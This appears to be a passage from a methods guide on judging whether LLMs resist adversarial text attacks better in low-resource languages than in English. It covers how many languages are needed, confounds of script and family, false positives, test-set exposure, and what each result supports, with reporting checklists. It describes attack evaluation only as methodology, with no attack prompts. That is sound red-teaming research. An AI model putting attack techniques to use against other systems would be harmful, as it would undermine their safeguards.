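| 10 | 300 | 0.054 | ±0.12 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 0.051 | ±0.12 |
| 40 | 300 | 0.027 | ±0.05 |

Quadrupling the number of languages more than halves the margin, whereas using a hundred times as many items barely changes it. Survey researchers have the same problem with countries. In *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects*, Bryan and Jenkins (2016) found in simulations that when a survey covers many people but few countries, estimates of effects on individuals are reliable but estimates of country effects often are not. Recommended minimums range from 15 to 50 countries, depending on the complexity of the model, according to *Estimation of country-level effects in cross-national survey research using multilevel modelling* (Damian, Meuleman and van Oorschot, 2022).

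Related languages add less information than unrelated ones, because a model that does well in Hindi is likely to do well in Marathi. For example, most of the low-resource languages in Lent's main comparison are from India and use non-Latin scripts. A difference between such a group and a mostly European one could come from script, language family or tokenisation instead of the amount of text.

Statistical adjustment cannot separate these factors if they always occur together. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) modelled accuracy in up to 63 languages but could not separate the effects of script and family from those of several measures of distance from English. For text generation, they had only 12 languages, mostly from India, and judged that too few to estimate script and family effects.

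It is better to choose languages that share a family and script but have very different amounts of text. Enevoldsen and colleagues included Icelandic, Danish, Dutch, German and English, which are all Germanic and use the Latin script. A robustness study could add a similar series from another family. The available tests make this difficult. In the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, 83 of 219 languages were Indo-European, while many families had fewer than five languages.

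Testing many language pairs or models also increases the risk of false positives. In a simulation with four equally good models, Mandujano Reyes found at least one false positive among the six pairwise model comparisons 19% of the time. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%.

### From results to explanations

In this table, "advantage" means a lower attack success rate for the LLM in L than in English. The first four rows apply only if the intervals are narrow enough to support the pattern.

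| Result | Likeliest explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The advantage disappears on new items because the rate in L rises; the reference model does not change | recall in L that survives edits | whether the new L texts are unusually hard for this LLM |
| The advantage disappears because the English rate falls; the reference model does not change | fragile recall in English | whether the new English texts are unusually easy for this LLM |
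| The advantage shrinks equally in both models | difficulty changed more in one language | length, topic and annotator agreement |
| The advantage appears only on new items | exposure hid it on the public set, or the new sets are poorly matched | which language's rate changed |
| The advantage stays, and the reference model has none | resilience or better knowledge of L | an encoder pretrained on the same text |
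| The advantage stays, and the reference model has it too | a weaker attack or easier texts in L | the readers' loss in each language |
| The accuracy drop is small in L, and clean accuracy is near the baseline | floor effect | whether to leave L out |
| The advantage shrinks, but the interval for the adjusted change includes zero | undecided | more items, or paired ones |

### What to report

- the exact model versions, their data cut-offs and the dates of the test texts
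- each language's resource class, family and script
- for every cell, the number of texts, the clean accuracy, the constant-answer baseline, the number of attacked answers and the number overturned
- the attack settings, the average number of queries and the readers' loss in each language
- the main comparison and its sample-size calculation, both fixed before the first test, and every other comparison tried
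- the adjusted difference in differences with its interval, how the items were paired, and the largest mismatch in difficulty that the conclusion survives
- the results on shared items and the accuracy under attack on all items
- each exposure test with its detection rate in each language
- a file with every model's answer to every item before and after the attack

A researcher can say that exposure caused a result only if they controlled which items the model saw. Singh trained two copies of each model on private facts needed to solve programming tasks. Each copy received the facts for a randomly assigned half of 1,024 tasks, so every task had an exposed and an unexposed result. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points across two models and two kinds of task. The invented study did not assign items at random, so its public and new sets may differ in ways that nobody measured.

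| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| public set only | "On this test, the attack overturned 28% of the model's correct answers in L and 40% in English." |
| public and new sets, adjusted interval includes zero | "The advantage in L was 12 points on the public set and 1 point on the new one. We cannot tell whether exposure explains the change." |
| the same, interval excludes zero after allowing for mismatch | "The advantage in L depends on the public test set, and exposure is a likely reason." |
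| the same, and someone has found the labelled L items in the training text | "The model had seen the test in L, which probably made it look more robust there." |
| randomly assigned exposure, followed by an attack | "Exposure at this dose lowered the attack success rate in this model." |
| an advantage on unseen items in dozens of languages, with family and script varied | "These models tend to be more robust in languages with less text." |

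The invented study has 300 attacked items per cell, and its results support the second wording. If it had 1,200 per cell and the same rates, they would support the third, as long as any mismatch in difficulty was under about 3 points.
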